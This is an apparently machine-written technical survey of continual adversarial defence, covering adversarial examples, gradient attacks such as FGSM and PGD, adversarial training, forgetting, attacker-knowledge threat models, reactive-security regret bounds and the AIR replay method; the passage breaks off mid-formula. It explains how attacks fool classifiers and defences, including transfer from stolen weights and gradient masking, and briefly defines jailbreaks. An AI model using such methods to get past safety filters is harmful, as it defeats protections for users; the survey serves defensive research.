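# Continual adversarial defence and the exposure of the defender's methods and weights

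## Adversarial examples, updated defences and what an attacker may know

In a continual adversarial defence, the defender trains a machine-learning model further whenever a new kind of attack appears, and tries to keep the model's resistance to older attacks. The more common practice is to train a model once, test it and leave it unchanged.

The attacks discussed here are adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as inputs designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it "dog". Malware authors alter a program until a detector classifies it as harmless. Users of language models write jailbreaks, which are prompts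 that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

### The limit on the attacker

The problem has no solution without some limit on the attacker, because anyone can stop a classifier from answering "cat" by swapping in a photograph of a dog. Researchers therefore choose a way to measure the distance between two inputs and set a maximum distance, or budget, usually written ε (epsilon). An altered input x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the distance between them is at most ε and the model gets x′ wrong. Researchers assume that such a small change cannot alter the right answer. Some attackers want any wrong answer, while those carrying out a targeted attack want a particular one.

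Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. A malware author, for example, does not care how close the altered file is to the original, as long as it still does its damage. A model that withstands attacks within a distance limit may therefore still fail against realistic ones, so a good score under such a limit is weaker evidence than a bad one.

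A linear classifier shows why small changes to an image can change its label. The classifier in this example multiplies each of 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1 by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero and "not cat" if it is below. Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain image scores +3. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the total by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 5, to −2, so the label flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.16.

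This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In general form, if a classifier has n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, so the damage grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same. They tested this on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% on the ordinary images to 99% on the altered ones. People can still read the digits after changes of that size.

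The same account may not explain deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because these networks are made of nearly linear parts. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this view. An image and its altered copy lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic holds for linear models, and attacks built on it also work on deep networks, but perhaps for a different reason.

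### The attack families

Four distance measures recur, and they allow the attacker to make quite different kinds of changes. The right-hand column below gives the smallest budget that would flip the label in the thousand-value example.

| Limit | What it bounds | Budget that flips the example |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ (l-infinity) | the largest change to any one value | just over 0.03 |
| l2 | the straight-line length of the whole change | about 0.95 |
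| l1 | the sizes of all the changes added together | just over 30 |
| l0 | how many values change at all | 31 values, if each can cross the full range |

An l∞ limit allows an attacker to change every pixel slightly, while an l0 limit allows them to change a few pixels by any amount. Training a model against one type of attack does not protect it well against the others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that a model trained only on l∞ adversarial examples had limited robustness under other distance measures.

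Other attacks fit none of these limits. Spatial distortion, described in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), moves pixels a short way along a smooth flow field, which bends shapes slightly without changing their colours. The recolouring attack in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies one colour function across the whole image, so every pixel of a given shade changes to the same new shade.

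Some names refer to the search procedure rather than the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each pixel would increase or decrease the error, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. On a linear classifier, this is exactly the attack in the example above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the result back within the limit. Two slower methods are also used in tests. CW searches for a change that is both small and damaging, and EAD does the same with a mixture of the l1 and l2 measures.

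*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, because researchers kept tuning PGD badly when testing their own defences and so overstated their results. The set contains two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only needs to query the model. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. The field adopted it, and the RobustBench leaderboard reports accuracy under AutoAttack for every defended model it lists, of which there were more than 120 by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

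When testers use several attacks, they can measure union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack. This is the figure that matches the threat, because an attacker can try every attack and keep what works. If one attack makes the model misclassify 30 images out of 100 and a second does the same to 30 others, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but union accuracy is 40%.

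### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single optimization problem. For a training set of N examples it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

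In this formula, xᵢ is the i-th training input, yᵢ its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that is large when the network gets the label wrong. The attacker adds a change δᵢ from the permitted set S, for instance all changes that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to xᵢ that makes the loss largest. The sum divided by N averages these worst-case losses over the training set. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that make this average as small as possible.

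For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. The attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which was 5 in the example, so training amounts to pushing every score past zero by at least that margin. Deep networks have no such formula, so the trainer has to search. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, keeps the correct labels and takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions, but neural networks do not quite meet its conditions. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss went down anyway.

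If the loss is small for every δ in S, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only S, and in practice it is only as good as the search for the worst δ. FGSM can be too weak a search. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Random noise is even weaker. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier made errors on 89.4% of FGSM examples with no special training, 86.2% after training with random pixel noise of the same size, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

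The method also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a normally trained network.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks that use only gradients would not find much worse changes than PGD does, and they restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images without finding an outlier. Croce and Hein later showed that, on other models, PGD can miss much worse changes if its step size or loss is poorly chosen. So even within a fixed S, the worst change that anyone has found can be replaced by a worse one as attacks improve.

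### Updating in stages, and forgetting

Adversarial training continually generates new examples, but the attack method and the set of permitted perturbations stay fixed. A continual defence has to cope when those change. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, describe the usual practice as one-shot, meaning that the model goes through a single stage of defence training and is static afterwards. In their continual setting, attacks arrive in sequence, and the model has to learn to resist each new one without losing its robustness to earlier ones. The inputs change between stages but the labels don't, so a distorted image of a cat is still labelled a cat.

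When a neural network is trained against one attack after another, each round changes the weights that held its earlier defences, and it can lose them. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhou and Hua measured it with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A network they trained first against PGD and then against FGSM ended with 60.2% accuracy under FGSM and 17.1% under PGD, while one trained on both attacks together kept 42.6% under PGD. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under PGD fell to 2.6%, against 94.3% with joint training. When they reversed the order on MNIST, training against FGSM first and PGD second, the network kept 96.5% accuracy under FGSM. This is plausible, since a defence against PGD, the stronger attack, should cover much of FGSM. A defender who updates against a weaker new attack may therefore be in more danger of forgetting than one who updates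 against a stronger one.

The obvious remedy is joint training on every attack so far, but Zhou and Hua give two reasons why a defender may not be able to use it. Privacy rules or the law may make the old data unavailable, and each retraining takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. Research on continual learning offers three other remedies.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. The defender stores real examples or, where that is impossible, generates imitations and trains the new model to match the previous model's outputs on them. Imitations preserve only the old behaviour that they happen to cover.

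Regularization adds a penalty to the loss instead of keeping old examples. The penalty grows as the new model's weights or outputs move away from the old model's. A heavy penalty prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, so the defender has to balance retaining old knowledge against learning new knowledge. This is known as the stability-plasticity trade-off.

The remaining remedy gives each task separate parameters, either by reserving part of the network for each attack or by adding a new module. Later training then doesn't overwrite the old weights. But the network grows with the number of attacks, and the defender needs a way to choose which part should handle a given input, which is difficult because the attacker is unlikely to reveal the method used.

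### The ladder of attacker knowledge

Papers usually classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box. White-box attackers know everything, including the weights. Black-box attackers can only send queries or work on substitute models, and grey-box attackers fall in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth level, no-box, for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. These labels are imprecise, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends listing what the attacker has. For a defence that changes over time, five things an attacker may have are worth distinguishing.

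The least informed attacker can only query the system. Finding an adversarial example this way is slower when the system returns only a label than when it returns a probability for each class, because probabilities make it easy to see whether a small change helped. An attacker who also knows the architecture and has the training data, or similar data, can train a substitute model, use full access to it to compute adversarial examples, and send them to the real system. Examples that fool the real system too are said to transfer. An attacker who also knows the defence method can train the substitute in the same way as the target.

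The next attacker holds the weights of an old version, which is a separate case only because the defender has since replaced the model. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers who have stolen earlier versions and can only query the current one. The attacker with the most knowledge holds the current weights and can compute gradients on the model under attack.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues measured how much some of these steps help an attacker. They attacked one defended CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, changing only the model used to compute the attack. Examples from a copy with ordinary training left the defended network at 86.0% accuracy, close to its 87.3% on unaltered images. Examples from an independent copy with the same adversarial training reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Using the network's own weights reduced it to 50.0%, and increasing the attack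 to twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. In this experiment, knowing the defence method helped the attacker more than the further step from a good copy to the real weights. These results come from one old network and also depend on the attack. CW did about as well as PGD with the real weights (46.8%) but transferred much worse from the independent copy (78.7%).

That experiment did not test an old version of the defender's model. An old version would probably help the attacker more than an independent copy if the defender made the new model by slightly adjusting the old one, and perhaps less if the defender retrained from scratch on different data. How much an update changes the model therefore matters for security as well as for forgetting.

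Researchers disagree to some extent about whether to limit the attacker's computing power as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects artificial limits because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. The 2025 paper on adversarial alignment counts computational effort among the attacker's capabilities, because real attacks take resources and a realistic threat model should reflect that. Both positions seem defensible, the first for measuring a model's worst case and the second for judging a deployed system whose operator can cut off a customer after too many odd queries.

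Knowledge matters most when the attacker uses it to design the attack. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence after that defence has been fully specified. (An adaptive defence is one that changes after deployment, by retraining or while it handles an input.) Carlini and colleagues regard any evaluation without adaptive attacks as fundamentally flawed, because every standard attack was designed around older defences. Their typical example is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless. PGD then stalls, and the measured accuracy looks excellent although the adversarial examples all still exist. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose raw class scores were so large that nearly every gradient entry rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work, and it changed none of the model's decisions. Later re-tests of published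 defences found many similar failures.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that if the defender modifies the defence after an evaluation, an attack must take account of the new version to count as adaptive. A defence that keeps changing therefore needs a new evaluation after each update.

### Why weights make a poor key

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a defender can't reasonably assume a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has no access to the model. A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret, provided that it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each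 input meet both conditions. A single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A defender can replace a cryptographic key in a moment, and the new key is unrelated to the old one. Replacing a network's weights requires training and possibly new data. Shan and colleagues give medical imaging as an example of where data is hard to replace, since a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions took 20 years to assemble at two sites. Retraining also protects less than a new key would, because adversarial examples made with the stolen model may transfer to its replacement. The two models learned the same task, so they tend to make similar mistakes.

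An attacker does not need to extract the exact weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that queries with labelled answers can be enough to recover usable gradients. Companies still keep weights secret, and the gap between 64.2% and 50.0% suggests that this helps. Shan and colleagues accept that existing defences give reasonable protection against attackers who can only query the model. They object that this protection is lost once someone breaches the server, which they think will eventually happen with a valuable model.

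To interpret a test of an updated defence, readers therefore need to know which version of the defence the testers used to compute their attacks and what they let the attacker know. If a team updates a model, reuses adversarial examples computed on the previous version and reports that accuracy has risen, it has measured how well attacks transfer from the old version to the new one. That is the right measurement if the attacker has the old weights and nothing better. It is of little use if the attacker may have the new weights or can train a good copy of the new model. On Mądry and colleagues' network, a comparable difference in the source of the attack changed accuracy from 50% to 86%.

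## Reactive security: a proof that learning from past attacks can match a fixed defence

A defender who retrains a model only after an attack is always one move behind the attacker. Before adversarial training existed, researchers were already studying whether such a defender can still do well, first with spam filters and computer networks.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each word based on how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, then sums the scores. The spammer had complete knowledge of the filter and could add at most 20 words to an email. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 ordinary emails, the filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, which calculated the spammer's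 best changes and allowed for them, missed 93 and blocked no ordinary mail.

Dalvi and colleagues then had the spammer and the filter take turns responding to each other's last move. The filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added the words that the current filter associated most strongly with ordinary mail. Those words stopped helping once the filter was retrained on spam that contained them, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter then associated them with ordinary mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a classifier, and studied how attackers could learn enough about one to defeat it.

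### The game on a graph

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who reacts to attacks need not end up in such a cycle. Their defender is a company's security chief who cannot afford to fix every vulnerability. They represent the company's system as a graph. Each point is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. The attacker chooses a path from a starting point and collects a reward at each point along it.

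The defender has a budget B and spends an amount d(e) on each edge e. Each edge also has an attack surface w(e), which is larger if the edge is harder to defend. To use a path a, the attacker pays

$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)}$$

The defence therefore makes an attack more expensive but never blocks it. The attacker's profit is the reward minus the cost, and the return on attack is the reward divided by the cost.

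In each round, the defender commits to an allocation, and the attacker, who can see it, then chooses a path. Afterwards the defender learns that path and the attack surfaces along it, but not the rewards. The defender knows nothing about edges that no attack has used.

### Three rounds of multiplicative weights

The defender's rule is an existing method from online learning, the study of learners that make a decision in every round and see the result before the next. It is known as multiplicative weights. If P_t(e) is the share of the budget on edge e in round t, the next share is

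$$P_{t+1}(e)=\frac{P_t(e)\,\beta^{-1/w(e)}}{Z_t}\ \text{ if the attack used } e,\qquad P_{t+1}(e)=\frac{P_t(e)}{Z_t}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here β is between 0 and 1, so the factor for an attacked edge is above 1. Z_t rescales the shares to add up to 1. An edge with a small attack surface gets a larger increase, because money spent defending it raises the attacker's cost more.

Suppose three edges, A, B and C, lead from the start to three separate targets. The defender knows all three edges, each edge has an attack surface of 1, and the budget is 84. When β is 1/2, an attack on an edge doubles its weight before the rescaling.

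| Round | On A | On B | On C | Attacked edge | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | A | 28 |
| 2 | 42 | 21 | 21 | A | 42 |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 14 | B | 14 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 12 | | |

The weights are 2:1:1 after the first attack, 4:1:1 after the second and 4:2:1 after the third. The attacker has paid 84 in total. The best fixed allocation in hindsight puts the whole budget on A, which would have cost the attacker 84 + 84 + 0 = 168. Regret is the defender's shortfall compared with this allocation, which is 84 here, or 28 per round. The competitive ratio is the return on attack against the reactive defender divided by the return against the best fixed defence. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the ratio is 168/84 = 2.

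### The theorem

Three rounds are too few for the defender to learn much. The theorem concerns what happens over many. For every system, every sequence of attacks a₁, …, a_T and every fixed allocation d*, Barth and colleagues prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d^{*})\;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T}$$

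Here |E| is the number of edges, and the term with the bar is the average of 1/w(e) over all edges. The defender starts with no knowledge of the graph and sets β after round s to 1/(1 + √(2 log|E_s|/(s+1))), where E_s is the set of edges that attacks have used so far. The first attack on each edge meets no defence, but this adds only the term with the bar, which shrinks quickly as T grows.

With the three edges and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so the attacker's average profit per round is at most about 2.1 higher than it would be against the best fixed allocation. For comparison, even an equal split would cost the attacker 28 per round.

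A second theorem covers the return on attack. If the graph has more than one edge, the competitive ratio is at most 1 + α, for any α above zero, once

$$T\ \ge\ \left(\frac{13}{\sqrt2}\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)\sum_{e\in \text{inc}(s)}w(e)\right)^{2}\log|E|$$

where inc(s) is the set of edges that touch the starting point. For a ratio of 1.1 on the three edges, this condition requires about 101,000 rounds. The constants are loose, because the profit bound by itself already puts the ratio below 1.09 after 1,000. The paper's introduction mentions 1/ε rounds for a ratio of 1 + ε, but the condition in the theorem grows with the square of 1/α.

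No reactive defender can improve on that square by more than a constant factor. Barth and colleagues show this with an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between two edges. Past attacks then don't help predict the next one, so any reactive defender makes the attacker pay half the budget per round on average. But by chance, one edge comes up more often than the other by an amount that grows as √T, and a fixed defender with hindsight would have spent the whole budget on that edge.

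The proof compares the reactive defender with an unusually well-informed planner. A real planner may not know which target the attacker values. If only one of n equally exposed targets is worth attacking, a planner who doesn't know which one has to split the budget equally. The attacker's return is then n times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable target. The reactive defender finds that target by watching where the attacks go.

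### Why knowing the algorithm doesn't help the attacker

The reactive defender doesn't rely on secrecy or on a guess about the attacker. The three-edge example shows why. If p_t is the share of the budget on the edge attacked in round t, doubling that edge's weight multiplies the total weight by 1 + p_t. Over the three rounds in the table, the factors are 4/3, 3/2 and 7/6, so the total rises from 3 to 7.

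If the attacker uses one edge n times, its weight reaches 2ⁿ, and the total can't be smaller than that. So the product of all the factors is at least 2ⁿ/3. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 + p) is never more than p, gives

$$\sum_t p_t\ \ge\ 0.69\,n-1.10$$

The attacker pays 84 × p_t each round. Whatever attacks they choose, the total is at least 84 × (0.69n − 1.10), where n is the number of attacks on the most-used edge. Under the best fixed allocation, the attacker would have paid 84n. A β closer to 1 brings the 0.69 closer to 1 but makes the constant 1.10 larger, and the β in the theorem balances these two effects.

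An attacker who knows the algorithm can keep choosing poorly defended edges, but this spreads the attacks out. That keeps n low, in which case no fixed allocation would have done well either. The comparison also favours the fixed defence, because it uses attacks chosen against the reactive defender. An attacker facing the fixed allocation could choose the best path against it and do at least as well.

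### Reacting only to the latest attack

The guarantee depends on the defender remembering all past attacks and changing the allocation gradually. The next table shows the same three edges when the attacker always takes the cheapest one.

| Defender's rule | Average payment per round |
|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | 28 |
| Multiplicative weights, β = 0.955 (the value for 1,000 rounds) | 27.6 |
| Multiplicative weights, β = 0.5 | 21.9 |
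| Whole budget on the edge attacked most often so far | 9.3 |
| Whole budget on the edge attacked last | 0 after the first round |

Barth and colleagues write that if β is extremely small, the defender moves the whole budget to the most recent attack path. By their formula, this is true after the first attack, but later the budget goes to the edge attacked most often so far (the fourth row). They also advise security chiefs to discount older attacks exponentially, although their algorithm counts every past attack equally.

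Something similar can happen when a defender trains a classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier that the defender fully retrains each round on the attack against the previous version. Suppose a feature averages +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and the attacker may shift it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the averages to −0.3 and +0.3. The retrained classifier gives it a negative weight, the attacker shifts the averages the other way, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge when enough features are this weak. The game has a stable solution, in which the classifier ignores every such feature, but a defender who retrains only on the latest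 attack doesn't reach it.

### From budgets to neural networks

Barth and colleagues do not apply their theorem to neural networks, so we can only infer whether it carries over. The natural way to apply it is to treat each attack method as an edge and the network's resistance to that method as the budget on that edge.

The theorem assumes a liquid budget, meaning that the defender can move money between edges without loss. If the defender moves 14 units from edge A to edge B and back, A is as well defended as before. A network's resistance can't be moved this way, because training against new attacks can erode resistance to old ones (catastrophic forgetting), and restoring it takes more training. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover a single network that the defender keeps retraining. It would fit better if the defender kept several separately trained networks and used multiplicative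 weights to decide how often each one answers, because updating these frequencies doesn't change the networks. The attacker could know the frequencies, as long as the choice of network for each input was random. But the guarantee would then be relative to the best single network in the collection.

The defender also has to observe the attacks. A company can reconstruct an intrusion from its logs, but an image classifier's mistake goes unnoticed until someone who knows the right label checks. Spam filters come closer to meeting this requirement because users report the spam that gets through, though attackers may corrupt those reports. If nobody notices an attack, its edge gains no weight and becomes cheaper to attack as the defender moves budget to other edges.

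Another difference is that attackers in the game pay a cost every time they use an edge. An adversarial example may take many queries to find, but reusing it takes almost no effort until the defender updates the model. Barth and colleagues accept that a step function would describe individual software patches better than their linear cost does. They also exclude catastrophic attacks, which leave the defender no later round in which to use what it learned. A photo-tagging service can survive thousands of errors, but a single failure of a filter that blocks instructions for weapons may be catastrophic.

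Low regret guarantees only that a defender does nearly as well as the fixed defence it is compared with. If no available network could do better than Mądry and colleagues' did under twenty-step PGD, a defender with zero regret would still misclassify more than half of the attacked images. Barth and colleagues report similar bounds for a somewhat higher standard, in which the reactive defender is compared with one who may reallocate the budget a fixed number of times.

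### Later theorems about classifiers

Later work replaces the list of edges with a class of possible classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a setting close to continual adversarial defence, in which the attacker knows the current classifier and alters ordinary inputs as they arrive. The defender doesn't know which alterations are possible, but sees each successful attack with its correct label and can then update. The paper's limits on the total number of successful attacks depend on the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner while staying consistent with some classifier in the class.

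This number can be infinite even for very simple classifiers. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether a number between 0 and 1 is above an unknown threshold. The adversary asks about 0.5 and declares the answer wrong, which leaves half the interval for the threshold. It then asks about the middle of that half, and can continue forever. On a computer, numbers have finite precision, so the dimension is at most the number of bits in the weights. For a network with ten million 16-bit weights, that limit is 160 million mistakes, which is too high to be useful.

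With a safety margin that keeps the threshold at least 0.01 away from every number the adversary asks about, the adversary can force only five mistakes. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, generalize this by comparing the learner with the best classifier that has to be right on everything within a distance γ of each input. The regret then grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ, inside a square root. This comparison is easier on the learner, because a competing classifier that is right on an input but wrong on something close to it counts as wrong. The bound also grows with the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and they prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in general.

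Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies a learner that sees an altered input, predicts a label, and then receives the original input and its true label. If some classifier in the class is right on every permitted alteration, the best achievable limit on mistakes equals a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for the alterations. If the learner knows only that the attacker's set of alterations is one of k candidates, the limit is (L + 1) × log₂k, where L is the dimension for the true set. With L = 5 and eight candidates, the limit is 18 mistakes. A deployed classifier rarely receives the original input, and Ashkezari leaves open whether learning is possible without it.

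The learner can also decline to answer. In the model introduced by *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), an attacker inserts any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner pays for mistakes and for declining ordinary inputs, but not for declining inserted ones. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that a learner who knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can limit its mistakes over T rounds to

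$$\frac{d\,\log(1+T)}{\log(4/3)}$$

while declining at most two ordinary inputs on average. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This is finite for thresholds, where the Littlestone dimension is not. With d = 10, the limit is about 480 mistakes in a million rounds. Once d passes about 21,000, as it very likely does for large neural networks, the limit exceeds a million and guarantees nothing over that many rounds.

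## Training on attacks one after another: Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (2024)

Learning theorems limit mistakes too loosely to predict how much a large image classifier will forget when its defender retrains it, so researchers have to measure the forgetting. Zhou and Hua measured it for short sequences of attacks and proposed a remedy called Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), which stores no old examples.

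At stage t, the defender has the network from stage t − 1 and labelled training examples for the new attack, but no examples from earlier stages. After the final stage, Zhou and Hua test the network on every attack in the sequence.

Researchers classify continual learning problems by what changes between training stages. In class-incremental learning, each stage adds new classes. In task-incremental learning, each stage is a separate task, and the network is given the task each input belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the inputs change, as when a classifier trained on photographs also has to handle drawings.

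Zhou and Hua consider continual defence closest to domain-incremental learning, because the classes never change and one output layer can serve every attack. Their method depends on this setting. The FGSM and PGD copies of a photograph both lie close to the original, so a defender who has the new copy already has something similar to the old one and may not need a large memory of old examples.

### What the network forgets

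For CIFAR-10, Zhou and Hua used a 34-layer network and a budget of ε = 8/255, so an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. PGD took ten steps of 2/255. The table compares AIR and two other remedies with the plain and joint training described earlier, with PGD as the first attack and FGSM as the second.

| Method | Under PGD (old attack) | Under FGSM (new attack) |
|---|---|---|
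| Plain adversarial training | 17.14% | 60.24% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 24.44% | 45.18% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 42.51% | 44.54% |
| AIR | 43.00% | 52.26% |
| Joint training on both attacks | 42.56% | 49.81% |

AIR came out slightly ahead of joint training, which is supposed to be the upper limit because it uses all the data at once. Zhou and Hua suggest that learning the first attack prepares the network for the second. The half-point lead under PGD could also be chance, since they don't report the spread over repeated runs. AIR preserved an ordinary level of robustness but did not raise it. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD with the same budget.

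Plain training forgets more when the attacks go from hard to easy. Zhou and Hua attribute this to weak attacks being easy to learn, so the network overfits to them and gets stuck in a poor solution. In their experiments, plain training scored ten points higher than joint training under FGSM, but the plainly trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.17%. A more specific explanation is probably that the second stage taught the network to recognize the particular changes FGSM makes, so some of the "forgetting" may be the failure of FGSM training that Mądry and colleagues had already seen.

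That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears without FGSM. When the second stage used unaltered photographs, plain training left the model with 15.19% accuracy under PGD. A company that further trains a defended model on ordinary new data might lose its defence in the same way.

Zhou and Hua also trained on PGD with two budgets, 80/255 and 8/255. Training on the strong attack and then the weak one left 10.89% accuracy under the strong attack, while the reverse order left 36.59% under the weak one. They conclude that resistance to large changes does not guarantee the best resistance to small ones. But the strong attack may have been weaker than its budget suggests. If they kept the main tests' settings of ten steps of 2/255 each, the attack could move a pixel at most 20/255 from where the search started.

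On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, plain training caused much less forgetting. After training on PGD and then FGSM, the plainly trained model still had 20.89% accuracy under PGD, compared with 21.45% for joint training. AIR raised this to 23.40% but lowered accuracy under FGSM by about three points.

### How AIR makes its replay data

In AIR, the defender freezes a copy of the network from stage t − 1 as a teacher and trains the new network to give similar outputs while it also learns the new attack. Comparing their outputs requires input images, and the old ones are no longer available.

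The new adversarial examples can't fill this role as they are, because the teacher was never trained on the new attack and will often misclassify them. If it labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", the new network can't match both the teacher and the correct label. AIR therefore derives two other kinds of image from the new examples.

The isotropic copies come from adding random noise to a new example x and then rotating, cropping, flipping or partly erasing it:

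$$x^{IR}=T(x+\lambda r)$$

Here r is Gaussian noise, λ sets its strength, and T is the random transformation. Adversarial changes are finely tuned, so the noise and transformation break up some of their pattern and weaken the attack, while the image still shows a cat. The loss L_IR measures how far the new network's output on this copy is from the teacher's.

The anisotropic examples are mixtures of two new examples:

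$$x^{AR}=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2$$

The defender draws the weight α at random between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose α is 0.6, x₁ is an attacked image of a cat and x₂ is an attacked image of a dog. A pixel with brightness 0.80 in the cat image and 0.30 in the dog image becomes 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. The defender mixes every pixel this way and feeds the result to both networks, which might produce the following outputs.

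| Output on the mixed image | Cat | Dog | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New network, before the update | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| New network, after some training | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

AIR measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Before the update it is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.19$$

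and after the training it is about 0.006. No true label enters this part of the loss. The aim is only to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including its doubts.

Zhou and Hua first tried another target. They ran the teacher on the cat and dog images separately and mixed its two outputs in the same 0.6 to 0.4 proportion. If the teacher's output for "cat" were 0.70 on the cat image and 0.40 on the dog image, the target for "cat" would be 0.58, although the teacher's output on the mixed image is 0.50. Training sometimes collapsed with these targets. The teacher's separate outputs are already unreliable on a new attack, and mixing them adds their errors together.

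The last part of AIR is a regularizer that ties each new example to its own noisy copy. The network processes both images twice, each time with a different random set of its units switched off, and the loss L_Reg grows with the difference between its outputs on the two images. The teacher already constrains the output on the noisy copy, so this links the new example to the old network indirectly. The full loss is

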